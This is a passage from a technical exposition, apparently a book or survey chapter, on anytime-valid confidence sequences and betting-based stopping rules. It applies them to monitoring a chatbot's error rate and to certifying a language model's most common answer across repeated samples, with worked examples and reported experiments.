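The series $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$ sums to $\pi^2/6$, so the shares add up to $\alpha$. The chance that at least one interval misses the truth is at most the sum of the individual chances, so the intervals form a confidence sequence. Replacing $\alpha$ by $\alpha_n$ in Hoeffding's formula gives half-widths of 0.259 at 100 answers and 0.095 at 1,000.

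Much of that width is wasted because consecutive looks use almost the same data. The 999th and 1,000th intervals will nearly always be right or wrong together, yet the 1,000th look gets only a millionth of the first look's share. A monitor who looked only after every hundredth answer would have used ten shares by the 1,000th answer and would get a half-width of 0.066, but would have no guarantee for any look in between.

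### Stitching

Howard and colleagues keep the guarantee at every answer with far fewer tests. They start from a bettor who never changes her stake. She rejects a candidate rate once the count of contradictions exceeds its expected value by more than a certain margin, which is a straight line in time because her stake is constant. One line is enough for a valid confidence sequence, but the interval eventually stops narrowing. Random fluctuations in the count grow roughly like the square root of time, so the line ends up far above them.

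Their remedy is to divide time into epochs, each longer than the last by a constant factor, and to use a different line in each, with a stake suited to that epoch. They split the error probability among epochs instead of looks. The "stitched" bound is a smooth curve just above the pieces.

Time here is measured by the accumulated variance of the scores. A chatbot with a 5% error rate adds about $0.05\times0.95=0.0475$ per answer, which comes to 47.5 after 1,000 answers. At a 50% error rate, the total would be 250. With epochs that grow by a factor of $e\approx2.72$, 47.5 falls in the fourth epoch, whose share of the allowed error probability is a sixteenth of the first's. If each answer were its own epoch, the thousandth answer's share would be a millionth of the first's.

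Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, use this bound in monitors that check a running system against a stated model. For scores between 0 and 1, the half-width is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2.13\,V_n\,g_n+1.76\,g_n^2}+1.33\,g_n}{n},\qquad g_n=2\log\frac{\pi\,(1+\log V_n)}{\sqrt6}+\log\frac2\alpha .$$

The clock $V_n$ is the sum of squared differences between each score and the average of the scores before it, or 1 if that sum is less than 1. At 1,000 answers and a 5% rate, $g_n$ is about 7.35 and the half-width is 0.039. At 100 answers the half-width is 0.193, because the terms in $g_n$ that don't depend on the variance still contribute a lot.

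The three constants match the general theorem of Howard and colleagues for epochs that grow by a factor of $e$ and shares that fall with the square of the epoch number. However, the formula printed in *Alignment Monitoring* has $\log V_n$ where the theorem has $1+\log V_n$. The misprint matters most at the start, because $V_n$ stays at its minimum of 1 while a chatbot has made no mistakes. $\log V_n$ is then 0, and the next step takes the logarithm of 0. A program using the printed formula would give no usable interval until $V_n$ was clearly above 1. At 1,000 answers, the misprint makes the interval only slightly too narrow, 0.037 instead of 0.039.

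The monitor can compare each score with any prediction made before the score arrives, not just the average of earlier scores, and better predictions keep $V_n$ small. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021), from which Henzinger and colleagues took their tools, recommends the running average as a reasonable default and notes that a cleverer choice may narrow the interval. If the shop knows that questions about gift cards cause most of the problems, it can predict a higher score for those. A bad prediction widens the interval but doesn't make it invalid.

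### Betting intervals

The confidence sequences built from one betting account per candidate rate do better still on the same data. For scores of 0 and 1 there is a version simple enough to check by hand. Against each candidate rate $m$, the bettor spreads her starting money evenly over all possible true rates from 0 to 1, as she did earlier over a grid of stakes. Howard and colleagues trace this strategy to Ville's thesis. After $n$ answers with $k$ contradictions, her total wealth is

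$$W_n(m)=\frac{1}{(n+1)\,\binom nk m^k(1-m)^{n-k}} .$$

The denominator is $n+1$ times the probability of exactly $k$ contradictions at rate $m$. A candidate rate therefore stays in the interval as long as the probability of the observed count at that rate is above $\alpha/(n+1)$. For 50 contradictions in 1,000 answers, the interval runs from 2.8% to 8.0%, with a half-width of 0.026. The stitched interval is symmetric and runs from 1.1% to 8.9%, but much of its lower half covers rates at which 50 contradictions would be very unlikely. For the shop's initial 28 contradictions in 400 answers, the betting interval runs from 3.3% to 12.5%, while the textbook formula gives 4.5% to 9.5%.

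| Half-width at $\alpha=0.05$ | 100 answers, 5% rate | 1,000 answers, 5% rate | 1,000 answers, 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, one look | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.031 |
| Hoeffding, one look | 0.136 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Hoeffding, error shared among all looks | 0.259 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Stitched, all looks | 0.193 | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Betting, all looks | 0.077 | 0.026 | 0.056 |

At a 5% rate, the betting interval is narrower than Hoeffding's interval for a single look, even though the betting interval is valid at every look. It is narrower because it uses better bets. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that Hoeffding's interval is a special case of betting, with a payoff that can be written as $e^{\lambda(X-m)-\lambda^2/8}$. This payoff is fair if the scores have the largest possible variance and worse than fair otherwise. With a stake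 of $\lambda=1$ and a true rate of exactly 5%, a bettor would lose about 9% of her wealth per answer on average, whereas she would lose nothing on average with the payoff $1+\lambda(X-m)$.

Asiaee's experiments show how much betting helps when the rate is close to 0 or 1. One experiment measures how much of one behaviour of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, comes from certain groups of its components. After 2,000 runs, the half-width was about 0.070 with Hoeffding and shared error, and about 0.005 with betting. In another experiment, a simplified image classifier agreed with the original in about 99% of tests. Certifying at least 90% agreement took 64 tests with betting and 1,141 with Hoeffding. For a second simplified classifier and a 95% target, it took 342 and 9,849 tests respectively. Two ways of simplifying the classifier differed by 0.033, which is conclusive with betting's margin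 of 0.016 but not with Hoeffding's 0.067. In 500 simulated runs per setting, the Hoeffding sequences never missed the truth, which suggests they are wider than necessary.

When the rate is near 50%, the variance is close to its maximum, so a bound that adapts to the variance gains little. In simulations by Howard and colleagues, a Hoeffding-based mixture did well for a fair coin but was far too wide for events with a probability of 1%. They also tried putting an estimated variance into a formula meant for a known one. For the 1% events, this produced too many false rejections, which is a concern when monitoring rare failures. Their last test used scores between −1.408 and 20, of which 99% were −1.408 or 1. A mixture like the one above was too wide there, since it uses the mean and the range but not the variance. The variance-adaptive bound was the only one that stayed both narrow and valid.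 For graded scores, then, a team would do better with stakes that follow an estimate of the variance, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend.

In the earlier ten-answer run, the lower limit never fell. Any monitor of a constant rate can narrow its intervals in this way, without weakening their coverage guarantee, by keeping the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit seen so far. If the rate drifts, however, these limits can cross and leave an empty interval. According to Howard and colleagues, one commercial system for A/B tests discards its data and starts again when this happens. They object that a very precise estimate is then replaced overnight by a very uncertain one, and that the last interval before the reset may have misled people. For a drifting rate, they prefer the intervals without this narrowing.

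### The iterated-logarithm limit

Better constructions can't remove the cost of continuous looking entirely. The law of the iterated logarithm, which earlier doomed the monitor with ordinary 95% intervals, also gives the size of the largest fluctuations. For independent answers with rate $p$, the gap between observed and true rate comes arbitrarily close, again and again, to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)\,\log\log n}{n}} .$$

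If the half-width stayed below this level by some fixed percentage, the interval would be certain to miss the true value eventually. The half-width can still fall below the level temporarily, because the limit applies only in the long run.

The limit, in standard errors, is $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$, or 1.97 at 1,000 answers, 2.29 at a million and 2.46 at a billion. It grows so slowly that the growth will hardly ever affect a monitor. Stitching achieves the same growth rate, but *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) calls this "mostly of theoretical interest", and Howard and colleagues advise against their own stitched formula unless simplicity is essential.

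They prefer mixtures, which spread the starting money over many stakes. A mixture's half-width eventually shrinks a little more slowly, like $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, but it is usually smaller over the range that matters. A mixture tuned for a chosen sample size has a half-width of 3.0 standard errors at that size and only 3.6 at a hundred times that size. Few experiments run past a hundred times their earliest sensible stopping point. The shop should tune for a fairly small sample, because the half-width, measured in standard errors, grows slowly above the chosen size but quickly below it.

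An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so an interval twice as wide needs four times as many answers to reach the same precision. The betting interval takes 1,000 answers to reach a precision of 0.026, which the textbook formula would reach after about 270. That is a large increase for someone who wants an estimate of a given precision. An alarm may need far fewer answers, because a bad chatbot may be detectable long before the interval is narrow.

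### The time to an alarm

The logarithm of the bettor's wealth is a sum with one term per answer. If the answers are independent with a true contradiction rate $q$, the average term is

$$g=q\log\bigl(1+\lambda(1-m)\bigr)+(1-q)\log(1-\lambda m),$$

the expected log-growth of her wealth. After $t$ answers, log-wealth is roughly $tg$, and the alarm goes off when it reaches $\log(1/\alpha)$, so

$$t\approx\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{g}.$$

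Suppose the bettor uses a stake of 5 against a limit of 5%, and the chatbot's true rate is 28.75%, the rate for which that stake is ideal. Each answer then adds an average of $0.2875\times1.749-0.7125\times0.288=0.298$ to the bettor's log wealth. The alarm level is $\log20=2.996$, so reaching it takes about $2.996/0.298\approx10$ answers.

The formula slightly underestimates the average number of samples because it leaves out overshoot. The last jump adds at most $\log5.75=1.749$ to log-wealth, so the true average lies between 10 and 16.

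No other monitor can beat 10 on average if it has the same lifetime false-alarm limit and is certain to catch this fault. To see why, let $L$ be the likelihood ratio at the moment of the alarm, the probability of the answers at rate $q$ divided by their probability at rate $m$. Reweighting from one rate to the other gives

$$\mathbb{P}_m(\text{alarm})=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac1L\right]\ge e^{-\mathbb{E}_q[\log L]}=e^{-g\,\mathbb{E}_q[t]},$$

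where $g$ is the growth under the ideal stake. The inequality holds because the exponential function is convex. If the left side is at most $\alpha$, then $\mathbb{E}_q[t]$ must be at least $\log(1/\alpha)/g$.

The wait grows quickly as the violation shrinks. Every row of the table uses a limit of 5%. The first column of waiting times is for a bettor who knows the true rate and picks the ideal stake, the second is for one who always stakes 5, and the third is for one who spreads her money evenly over all rates. None of the figures account for the overshoot.

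| True rate | Ideal stake | Stake of 5 | Money spread over all rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.75% | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 20% | 21 | 25 | 34 |
| 15% | 43 | 170 | 75 |
| 10% | 145 | wealth shrinks | 300 |
| 7% | 800 | wealth shrinks | 1,900 |
| 6% | 3,000 | wealth shrinks | 8,100 |

For small violations, $g$ with the ideal stake is close to $(q-m)^2/\bigl(2m(1-m)\bigr)$, so halving the excess over the limit roughly quadruples the wait. Tightening the error level lengthens the wait much less. Moving from $\alpha=5\%$ to 1% raises $\log(1/\alpha)$ from 3.0 to 4.6 and the wait by about half, and moving from 5% to 0.1% a little more than doubles the wait. A team that gets too many false alarms can therefore reasonably lower $\alpha$, but detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes thousands of scored answers even at $\alpha=5\%$.

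The bettor who doesn't know the rate has to win back the money she lost on wrong guesses about it. Her log-wealth trails the ideal bettor's by about $\tfrac12\log\bigl(n/(2\pi q(1-q))\bigr)$, or about 3.1 after 300 answers at a rate of 10%. This gap is about as large as the alarm level, so she needs about twice as many answers as the ideal bettor to raise the alarm.

These are averages, and single runs vary widely. At a true rate of 10% with the ideal stake, the standard deviation of the waiting time is about 130 answers, almost as large as the mean of 145. The formula also assumes that the fault is present from the first answer. If the fault starts later, as in the promotion example, the wait is longer.

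The same calculation gives the number of answers needed to show that a chatbot meets the requirement. With ideal bets on clean answers, the shop can conclude that the rate is below 5% after 59 answers if the true rate is 0%, about 250 if it is 2%, and about 2,700 if it is 4%. A fixed-sample test also needs 59 clean answers, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%, so checking after every answer requires no extra answers when the true rate is 0%. However, the bettor in that case stakes all her money on clean answers and would lose it all at the first contradiction.

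### Wald's test

The shop could use Wald's sequential probability ratio test with 5% as the acceptable rate, 10% as the unacceptable rate, and a 5% risk of error in each direction. The test tracks the wealth of a bettor who uses the ideal stake for a true rate of 10%. It raises the alarm if the wealth reaches 19 and accepts the chatbot if the wealth falls to 1/19. By Wald's approximations, which ignore overshoot, the test takes 128 answers on average if the true rate is 10% and 159 if it is 5%. A fixed-sample test with the same two error risks needs about 290 answers, whatever the true rate.

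Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error probabilities as small needs fewer samples on average under either hypothesis. The result assumes that answers are independent and that the true rate is exactly 5% or 10%. If the true rate is 7%, the likelihood ratio has almost no drift in either direction, so the test takes longer, around 230 answers on average, and accepts the chatbot somewhat more than half the time. The test is suitable only if the shop would accept either decision at 7%, as it implied by declaring itself indifferent to rates between 5% and 10%.

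Wald's test has a lower threshold, which the open-ended bettor lacks. With the same stake, she needs 145 answers on average at a rate of 10%, compared with 128 for Wald's test, but she never misses the fault. At a rate of 5%, she will probably never stop. The interval with three verdicts can end the wait when the rate is clearly below the limit. If a chatbot's rate is exactly 5%, the interval will most likely leave the case undecided forever.

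Wald's thresholds also depend on his stopping rule, which requires the shop to stop when it reaches the lower threshold. If the shop carries on because the result looks odd, the alarm level of 19 guarantees only that the false-alarm probability is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. That is slightly above the intended 5%, but the promised 5% risk of missing a fault no longer applies.

### Planned looks and fixed samples

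Group-sequential designs are a middle option between a fixed sample and continuous monitoring. They come from clinical trials and allow a few planned looks at the data, with a stricter significance threshold at each look. McPherson's threshold of 1.07% for each of ten looks corresponds to 2.55 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single look and at least 3.0 for the tuned mixture, which allows any number of looks. At 1,000 answers and a 5% rate, 2.55 standard errors gives a half-width of 0.018, clearly narrower than the 0.026 from betting.

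Howard and colleagues concede this advantage, but note that such designs usually rely on a normal approximation, whereas their own bounds hold exactly at every sample size. The approximation can be poor when contradictions are rare and the looks come early. The schedule of looks is a bigger problem for a monitor. If the ten looks come after every hundredth answer, a chatbot with a contradiction rate of 28.75% keeps answering customers until at least the hundredth answer, while the bettor who spreads her money over all rates would typically stop it after about 14. Lindon, who works at Netflix, makes the same argument against group-sequential methods for software releases, where a fault keeps harming users until someone notices it.

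A betting monitor stays valid when it is checked in batches, but the alarm comes later and wealth overshoots the threshold by more. Howard and colleagues mention that statisticians have long corrected Wald-type tests for overshoot, and that the correction makes these tests competitive with group-sequential designs when data arrive in groups. They leave open whether the same correction works without assumptions about the distribution.

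A fixed sample still makes sense when the shop has to pay for all its labels at once, or when nobody could act before the last answer is in. It gives the narrowest interval at the planned size, and the labeling cost is known in advance. In the 5%-against-10% example, the fixed test needs 290 answers, slightly fewer than the 300 or so that a bettor needs when she doesn't know the rate. At a true rate of 20%, she would need about 34, while the fixed test would still take 290. At 7%, the fixed test raises the alarm a little less than half the time. If it doesn't, the shop may not add another 200 answers and test again at the same level. The bettor can keep going and will raise the alarm after about 1,900 answers on average.

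## Experiments on repeated answers to one prompt

A language model may give different answers when it receives the same maths problem repeatedly. Self-consistency, a method that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, samples several answers to one prompt and keeps the most common one. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Google's PaLM-540B model got 56.5% right with a single chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A vote can help even when most answers are wrong. If 30% of the answers are correct and the other 70% are spread over many different mistakes, the correct answer is still the most common.

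Forty answers cost about forty times as much as one, and on an easy problem the first ten may already agree. Adaptive-Consistency (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to reduce the number of answers, stops sampling once a simple Bayesian calculation on the votes so far shows strong enough agreement. In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) note that such methods aim for a good trade-off between accuracy and cost. These methods don't limit the probability of stopping on the wrong answer.

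The votes can reveal the mode, which is the answer the model would give most often over an unlimited number of tries, but not which answer is true. A certificate for an answer is therefore a claim that the answer is the mode. The null hypothesis is that it isn't, and the certificate is wrong if the null hypothesis is true.

### The Martingale Majority Certificate

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, proposed a stopping rule meant to limit the probability of a false certificate. Before each new answer, the rule identifies the leading answer and the runner-up. It then bets on the leader in two accounts, one against the runner-up and one against all the remaining answers combined. With a stake of one half, a new answer that matches the leader multiplies both accounts by 1.5. One that matches the runner-up halves the first account and leaves the second unchanged,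 and any other answer does the reverse. Sampling stops when both accounts have reached $1/\alpha$.

The account against "all the rest" makes it unnecessary to test every rare answer separately, because if the leader is more likely than all of them together, it is also more likely than each one.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tried the rule on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, with a limit of 100 answers per problem and $\alpha = 0.1$. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open-weight model, used 74.9 answers on average. The vote was right on 62.2% of the problems, the same as with all 100 answers. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.4 saved fewer than two more answers per problem. A much looser threshold should have saved more, so many problems probably used all 100 answers without reaching a certificate.

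One likely reason is that the rule stalls when many rare answers share a large part of the probability. Suppose a model gives one answer 35% of the time, another 20%, and hundreds of others 45% in total. The first answer is the mode, but it is less likely than the hundreds of others combined. The account that bets on the mode against this combined group has an expected payoff of $0.35\times1.5+0.45\times0.5+0.20\times1=0.95$, so the bettor loses about 5% per answer on average. More samples don't help, because she is betting that the mode is more likely than the group, which is false. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also describe a version that tracks more rivals individually, which leaves fewer answers in the combined group.

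Ota and colleagues also object to the proof. The leader can change during sampling, but the accounts are not restarted, so a new leader starts with wealth accumulated under an earlier one. The theorem covers the case in which in every round the leader is no better than its rival, but a certificate is false even if this holds only when sampling stops. Ota and colleagues say that separate accounts for every combination of leader and rivals would repair the proof, but each would need its own share of the error probability, so certificates would take longer.

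### How CITE decides

Ota and colleagues avoid both problems by naming one answer, the target, before sampling starts. Their method, CITE, also begins with a bet on the target against a single rival. After $N_{\text{target}}$ votes for the target and $N_{\text{rival}}$ for the rival, the bettor's wealth is

$$(1+\lambda)^{N_{\text{target}}}\,(1-\lambda)^{N_{\text{rival}}} .$$

Votes for answers other than the target and the rival don't change the wealth. If the rival is at least as likely as the target, the bet's expected gain is zero or negative, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever gets high. CITE needs to check only the rival with the most votes, because the wealth is lowest against that rival.

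With an error level of 0.05 and a stake of $\lambda=0.5$, if 12 of the first 13 answers match the target, wealth is $1.5^{12}\times0.5\approx64.9$. CITE splits the 5% equally between this bet and two bounds, so each can have a failure probability of up to 1/60. The target passes because its wealth is above the required level of 60.

Thirteen answers are not many, though, and the model's true favourite might not have come up yet. CITE rules this out by comparing two numbers:

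- $L$ is a lower bound on the target's probability. It comes from bets against candidate rates, like the lower limit for the shop's chatbot. With a stake of 1 against every candidate, 12 votes out of 13 give $L\approx0.51$.
- $U$ is an upper bound on the probability of any answer that hasn't appeared. After $t$ samples, it is the smallest $u$ for which $(1-u)^t/u\le\alpha/3$. For $t=13$ this gives $U\approx0.33$.

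Since 0.51 is greater than 0.33, no unseen answer can be as likely as the target unless one of the bounds is wrong. CITE certifies the target as soon as wealth against the runner-up is at least $3/\alpha$ and $L > U$.

Dividing by $u$ lets the bound cover an unlimited number of possible answers. An answer with probability $u$ stays unseen for $t$ samples with probability $(1-u)^t$. The formula gives each answer a share of the allowed error proportional to its probability. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the shares add up to $\alpha/3$, even if the possible answers are unknown.

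A certificate is false if some rival is at least as likely as the target, and a false certificate has a probability of at most 5%. If that rival has appeared by the time of the certificate, wealth against it must have reached 60, which happens with a probability of at most 1/60. If it hasn't appeared, $L$ can exceed $U$ only if $L$ is too high or $U$ is too low, and each of these also has a probability of at most 1/60, so the three bounds add up to 5%.

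If every answer so far matches the target, there is no rival answer to bet against, so only the bounds $L$ and $U$ matter. With a stake of 1, nine identical answers are just enough for $L$ (0.424) to exceed $U$ (0.423). The full method divides its starting capital among a grid of stakes.

### How many answers CITE needs

Let $p$ be the target's probability and $\delta$ its lead over the runner-up. Ota and colleagues prove that the average number of samples before a certificate is at most a constant times

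$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)+\log(1/\delta)}{\delta^2}+\frac{\log(1/\alpha)+\log(1/p)}{p} .$$

The left-hand term accounts for beating the runner-up, and the right-hand term accounts for ruling out unseen answers. The number of possible answers appears in neither term. The proof assumes that the bettor's grid includes a stake between $\delta/8$ and $\delta/4$. A user who can name the smallest lead worth detecting can build such a grid by repeatedly halving the stake.

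They also prove that any rule with the same error guarantee needs, in the worst case, at least a constant times

$$\log(1/\alpha)\left(\frac{p}{\delta^2}+\frac1p\right)$$

samples on average. Apart from the logarithms, the two expressions match as long as $p$ isn't small. At $p=0.05$, however, the $1/\delta^2$ in the upper bound is 20 times the $p/\delta^2$ in the lower one, and Ota and colleagues leave that gap open.

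For a particular model, a sharper result gives actual numbers. If the runner-up has probability $q$, no valid rule that is certain to certify eventually can need fewer than $\log(1/\alpha)/\rho$ samples on average, where

$$\rho=p\log\frac{2p}{p+q}+q\log\frac{2q}{p+q} .$$

The quantity $\rho$ measures how quickly the data can distinguish the model from one whose top two answers are tied. For small leads it is roughly $\delta^2/(4p)$.

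### Simulations

Ota and colleagues simulated models with five answer distributions, always at an error level of 0.05. The table compares CITE's average sample size with the minimum from the formula above, and shows how often each method certified the true mode within 2,048 answers.

| Possible answers | Top answer | Runner-up | Minimum average | CITE average | Certified by CITE | Certified by Martingale Majority Certificate |
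|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 15% | 21 | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 24% | 2.5% | 30 | 90 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 20% | 145 | 259 | 100% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 5% | 6,600 | – | 0.2% | 7.8% |
| 500 | 12% | 11% | 13,800 | – | 0.6% | 6.2% |

In the first three rows, CITE takes two to three times the theoretical minimum number of samples. The ratio is highest for the model with 5,000 answers, where the top answer is easy to distinguish from the runner-up but unseen answers are hard to exclude. In a separate simulation with a top answer at 24%, the comparison of $L$ and $U$ took about 70 samples, regardless of the lead.

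The middle row has the same distribution as the example in which the Martingale Majority Certificate stalled. The certificate succeeded here with 5,000 answers, even though the 24% favourite is far less likely than the remaining 73.5% combined. The simulation presumably used the version that tracks more rivals individually.

In the last two rows, where the lead is only one percentage point, no method certified the mode in more than 8% of runs, including two fixed-sample methods that Ota and colleagues used as baselines. The minimum average numbers of answers needed in these rows are 6,600 and 13,800, so 2,048 answers are too few for any method to certify the mode reliably.

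When the target was not the mode, CITE never certified it in the five settings, and the Martingale Majority Certificate certified it in at most 1.4% of runs. The gap in the Martingale Majority Certificate's proof therefore led to few, if any, false certifications here.

### Two language models

The same paper tests CITE on answers from two modest-sized open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b. The prompts were the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a maths competition for school students; ten problems from FrontierScience-Olympiad, which covers physics, chemistry and biology; and 72 patient records from ER-REASON. For each patient, the model had to state how urgent the case was and where the patient should go next, and two answers counted as the same vote only if both parts matched.

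Ota and colleagues collected 1,000 answers to each prompt and then drew 500 random samples of each size from this pool. The table gives the results for up to 1,024 answers, with the pool's most common answer as the target. The average number of answers covers only the runs that ended in a certificate.

| Model and task | Different answers seen | Certified by CITE | Average answers, CITE | Certified by Martingale Majority Certificate |
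|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, ER-REASON | 1.1 | 100% | 12 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2026 | 26 | 94.4% | 114 | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, FrontierScience | 160 | 56.3% | 436 | 28.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, ER-REASON | 4 | 91.5% | 128 | 86.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME 2026 | 44 | 82.9% | 177 | 55.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, FrontierScience | 250 | 47.5% | 495 | 20.0% |

Qwen3-30B nearly always gave the same answer each time it was asked about a given emergency-room case. CITE certified at least 98% of these cases, after about 12 answers on average, even when limited to 64 answers per case. Answers varied far more on FrontierScience. The Martingale Majority Certificate certified gpt-oss-20b's most common answer on two of the ten problems, after about 24 answers each, and made no progress on the other eight.

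Ota and colleagues also report that a simple fixed-sample test certified only 11% of the Qwen3-30B emergency cases, however many answers it had. This comparison makes CITE look better than it should, because the fixed-sample test, as implemented, seems to have been unable to certify anything until it had seen two different answers. It never certified on problems with unanimous answers. On an AIME problem where 999 of the 1,000 answers agreed, it certified in 64% of runs with 1,024 answers, which is also the chance of drawing the one different answer at least once.

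A stronger fixed-sample method, from a 2025 paper by Kim and Ramdas, certified up to 8.7 percentage points more often than CITE, but its error guarantee holds only if the results are checked once. Comparing the two gives a better idea of how much continuous checking lowers the certification rate.

Ota and colleagues checked for false certificates by setting the runner-up answer as the target, so that any certificate would be false. The highest false-certificate rate across all methods, problems and sample sizes was 5.2%, for gpt-oss-20b on ER-REASON. No other combination of model and task exceeded 1.2%. With so many comparisons, chance could produce a maximum of 5.2% if the true rate were 5%.

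The design makes the task easier than real use. A real user doesn't have a pool of 1,000 answers from which to read off the right target. Drawing at random from a stored pool also makes the answers independent, so the experiment can't test whether successive answers from a live endpoint are independent. For the maths and science problems, the prompts asked Qwen3-30B to solve each one in under 100 tokens and gpt-oss-20b to show no reasoning. With more room to reason, the models might have given the same answer more often.

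### Choosing the target

An anytime-valid guarantee lets the user decide when to stop after seeing the votes, but the user must pick the target answer without looking at the votes that will test it. Suppose a model chooses among 100 answers with equal probability, so no answer is the mode. The chance of a false certificate is at most 5% for any one target fixed beforehand. If the user instead always tests the current leader, a lucky run for any of the 100 answers can produce a false certificate, and the 5% limit doesn't cover that combined chance.

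Sometimes the target comes from outside the sample, as when the pharmacist asks whether the reference answer is the one the model gives most often. Otherwise, a small pilot sample can supply it. In *Realized versus Population Reliability*, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) choose the target from pilot answers and then test it on new ones, so the pilot answers don't count as evidence. If the target chosen this way isn't the mode, the test will most likely never certify it.

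A user who wants to certify the current leader without a pilot has to divide the error probability among all the answers that might lead. For a multiple-choice question with four options, each gets 1.25% instead of 5%, and the level the bet must reach rises from 60 to 240, which takes only about a third more answers. With free-form answers, there is no list to divide the error among. Ota and colleagues say that a correction over the changing sequence of leaders should work, but they don't know whether the sample size would still not depend on the number of possible answers.

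### Stopping by confidence

The rules so far give every vote the same weight. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also uses a confidence score for each answer, such as one based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or a rating from a separate model. For each candidate answer, CGES assumes that the candidate is correct and multiplies together one factor per sample. The factor is the sample's confidence score $C$ if the sample matches the candidate, and $(1-C)/(K-1)$ if it doesn't, where $K$ is the number of candidates. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives a probability for each candidate. Sampling stops when one of these probabilities exceeds a chosen threshold.

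Suppose there are three candidates: A, B and "something else". The model answers B three times with a confidence of 0.4 each time, then A once with a confidence of 0.95. The products are about 0.0257 for A, 0.0016 for B and 0.0007 for "something else". A therefore gets a probability of 92%, although B has three times as many votes. With a threshold of 90%, CGES would stop and return A.

On average across five benchmarks in maths, science and general knowledge, CGES reduced calls per question from 16.0 to 6.7. Its accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of an ordinary vote over 16 answers.

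CGES also has an error guarantee, but it covers whether the returned answer is correct, not whether it is the mode. At a threshold of 90%, the returned answer is wrong with probability at most 10%, with no correction for repeated looks. The proof requires the confidence score to equal the actual probability that the answer is correct, and errors to be spread evenly over the wrong candidates. CITE requires neither condition and assumes only independent answers from an unchanging distribution and a target chosen in advance.

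Aghazadeh and colleagues don't expect the stronger assumptions to hold in practice. They prove that CGES converges to the correct answer as the number of samples grows without limit, provided the noisy scores still tend to favour that answer. This result doesn't guarantee any particular error rate after seven samples. When the budget runs out, CGES returns its best guess, whereas CITE leaves the answer uncertified.

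Ota and colleagues describe a weighted version of CITE that uses confidence scores while keeping CITE's weaker assumptions. It certifies the answer with the highest average weight, and its error guarantee holds even if the weights are meaningless. In a simulation whose weights were designed to favour the top answer, weighting cut the average number of answers used from 235 to 48. The tests on real models used the model's own probability for its answer as the weight. Weighting made little difference on AIME and ER-REASON, and it lowered the certification rate for gpt-oss-20b on FrontierScience from 47.5% to 42.8%.

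### Agreement and truth

The correct answer to the last problem of AIME 2026 is 393, but all 1,000 of Qwen3-30B's answers were 243. CITE certified 243 after nine answers, just as it certified the correct answers to two other problems on which the model was unanimous. Nothing in the votes distinguishes the wrong answer from the correct ones. The certificate is still true, because 243 is the answer that the model gives most often.

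More votes make this problem worse. If a question has only two possible answers and the model picks the correct one with a probability $p$ below one half, the chance that the correct answer wins or ties a vote of $m$ samples is at most

$$e^{-2m(1/2-p)^2},$$

as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives from Hoeffding's inequality. For $p=0.4$ and 500 votes, that is less than 1 in 20,000. A single answer would have been right 40% of the time. Voting raised PaLM's average on GSM8K because the correct answer was the mode on enough of the problems, but this can fail on harder material. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurts small language models on most hard science problems.

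Agreement among a model's answers carries some information about how hard a problem is. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan measured the leading answer's margin over the runner-up on MATH-500, relative to the random variation in the votes. The margin was smaller and more variable on problems that the benchmark rates as harder, and they suggest that models seem to "know when they do not know". However, they compared the margin with difficulty, not with whether each certified answer was right. They also took these measurements after extra training that rewarded agreement among a model's answers. Such training strengthens whichever answer already leads, so wrong answers that lead are certified sooner, as well as right ones.

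A user who needs to know whether an answer is correct therefore has to check it against something other than the votes, such as a reference answer or a program that checks the solution. Even a certificate that the reference answer is the model's most common answer is weak evidence of reliability, since the most common answer can have a probability of only 20%. If the user wants to know how often the model departs from the reference, the right tool is a confidence sequence for that rate.

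### One prompt or many

A certificate for one prompt also gives little information about the model's answers to other prompts. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. They scored each answer $+1$ if it matched the target from the pilot sample and $-1$ if it didn't, so an average above zero means the model gives the target more than half the time.

On GSM8K the average over all prompts was 0.96, and a claim about typical prompts would have been as safe as a claim about any single one. On AIME the average was $-0.15$, which means the model gave the target only about 42% of the time, yet the betting rule issued a certificate on 24% of the individual prompts. These certificates may all be right about their own prompts. They would be misleading only as evidence that the model usually agrees with itself on AIME problems, a claim the 5% error limit doesn't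 cover.

Extra answers to the same prompt can't close this gap. On AIME, the correlation between the scores of two answers to the same prompt was 0.48. For estimating the average over all prompts, $n$ answers to one prompt are then worth

$$\frac{n}{1+0.48\,(n-1)}$$

independent ones. That comes to 1.98 for 20 answers and never exceeds 2.1. The same limit affects a single prompt if the samples branch from a shared beginning, as some search methods do to save computation: the certificate then holds for that beginning, while another one might have led to a different favourite.

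For claims about the model as a whole, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe place one bet per prompt, on the average score of its answers. This version issued no certificate on AIME. If the only limit is the total number of answers, they calculate that it is most efficient to use as many prompts as possible, once each.

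## Experiments comparing two versions of a model

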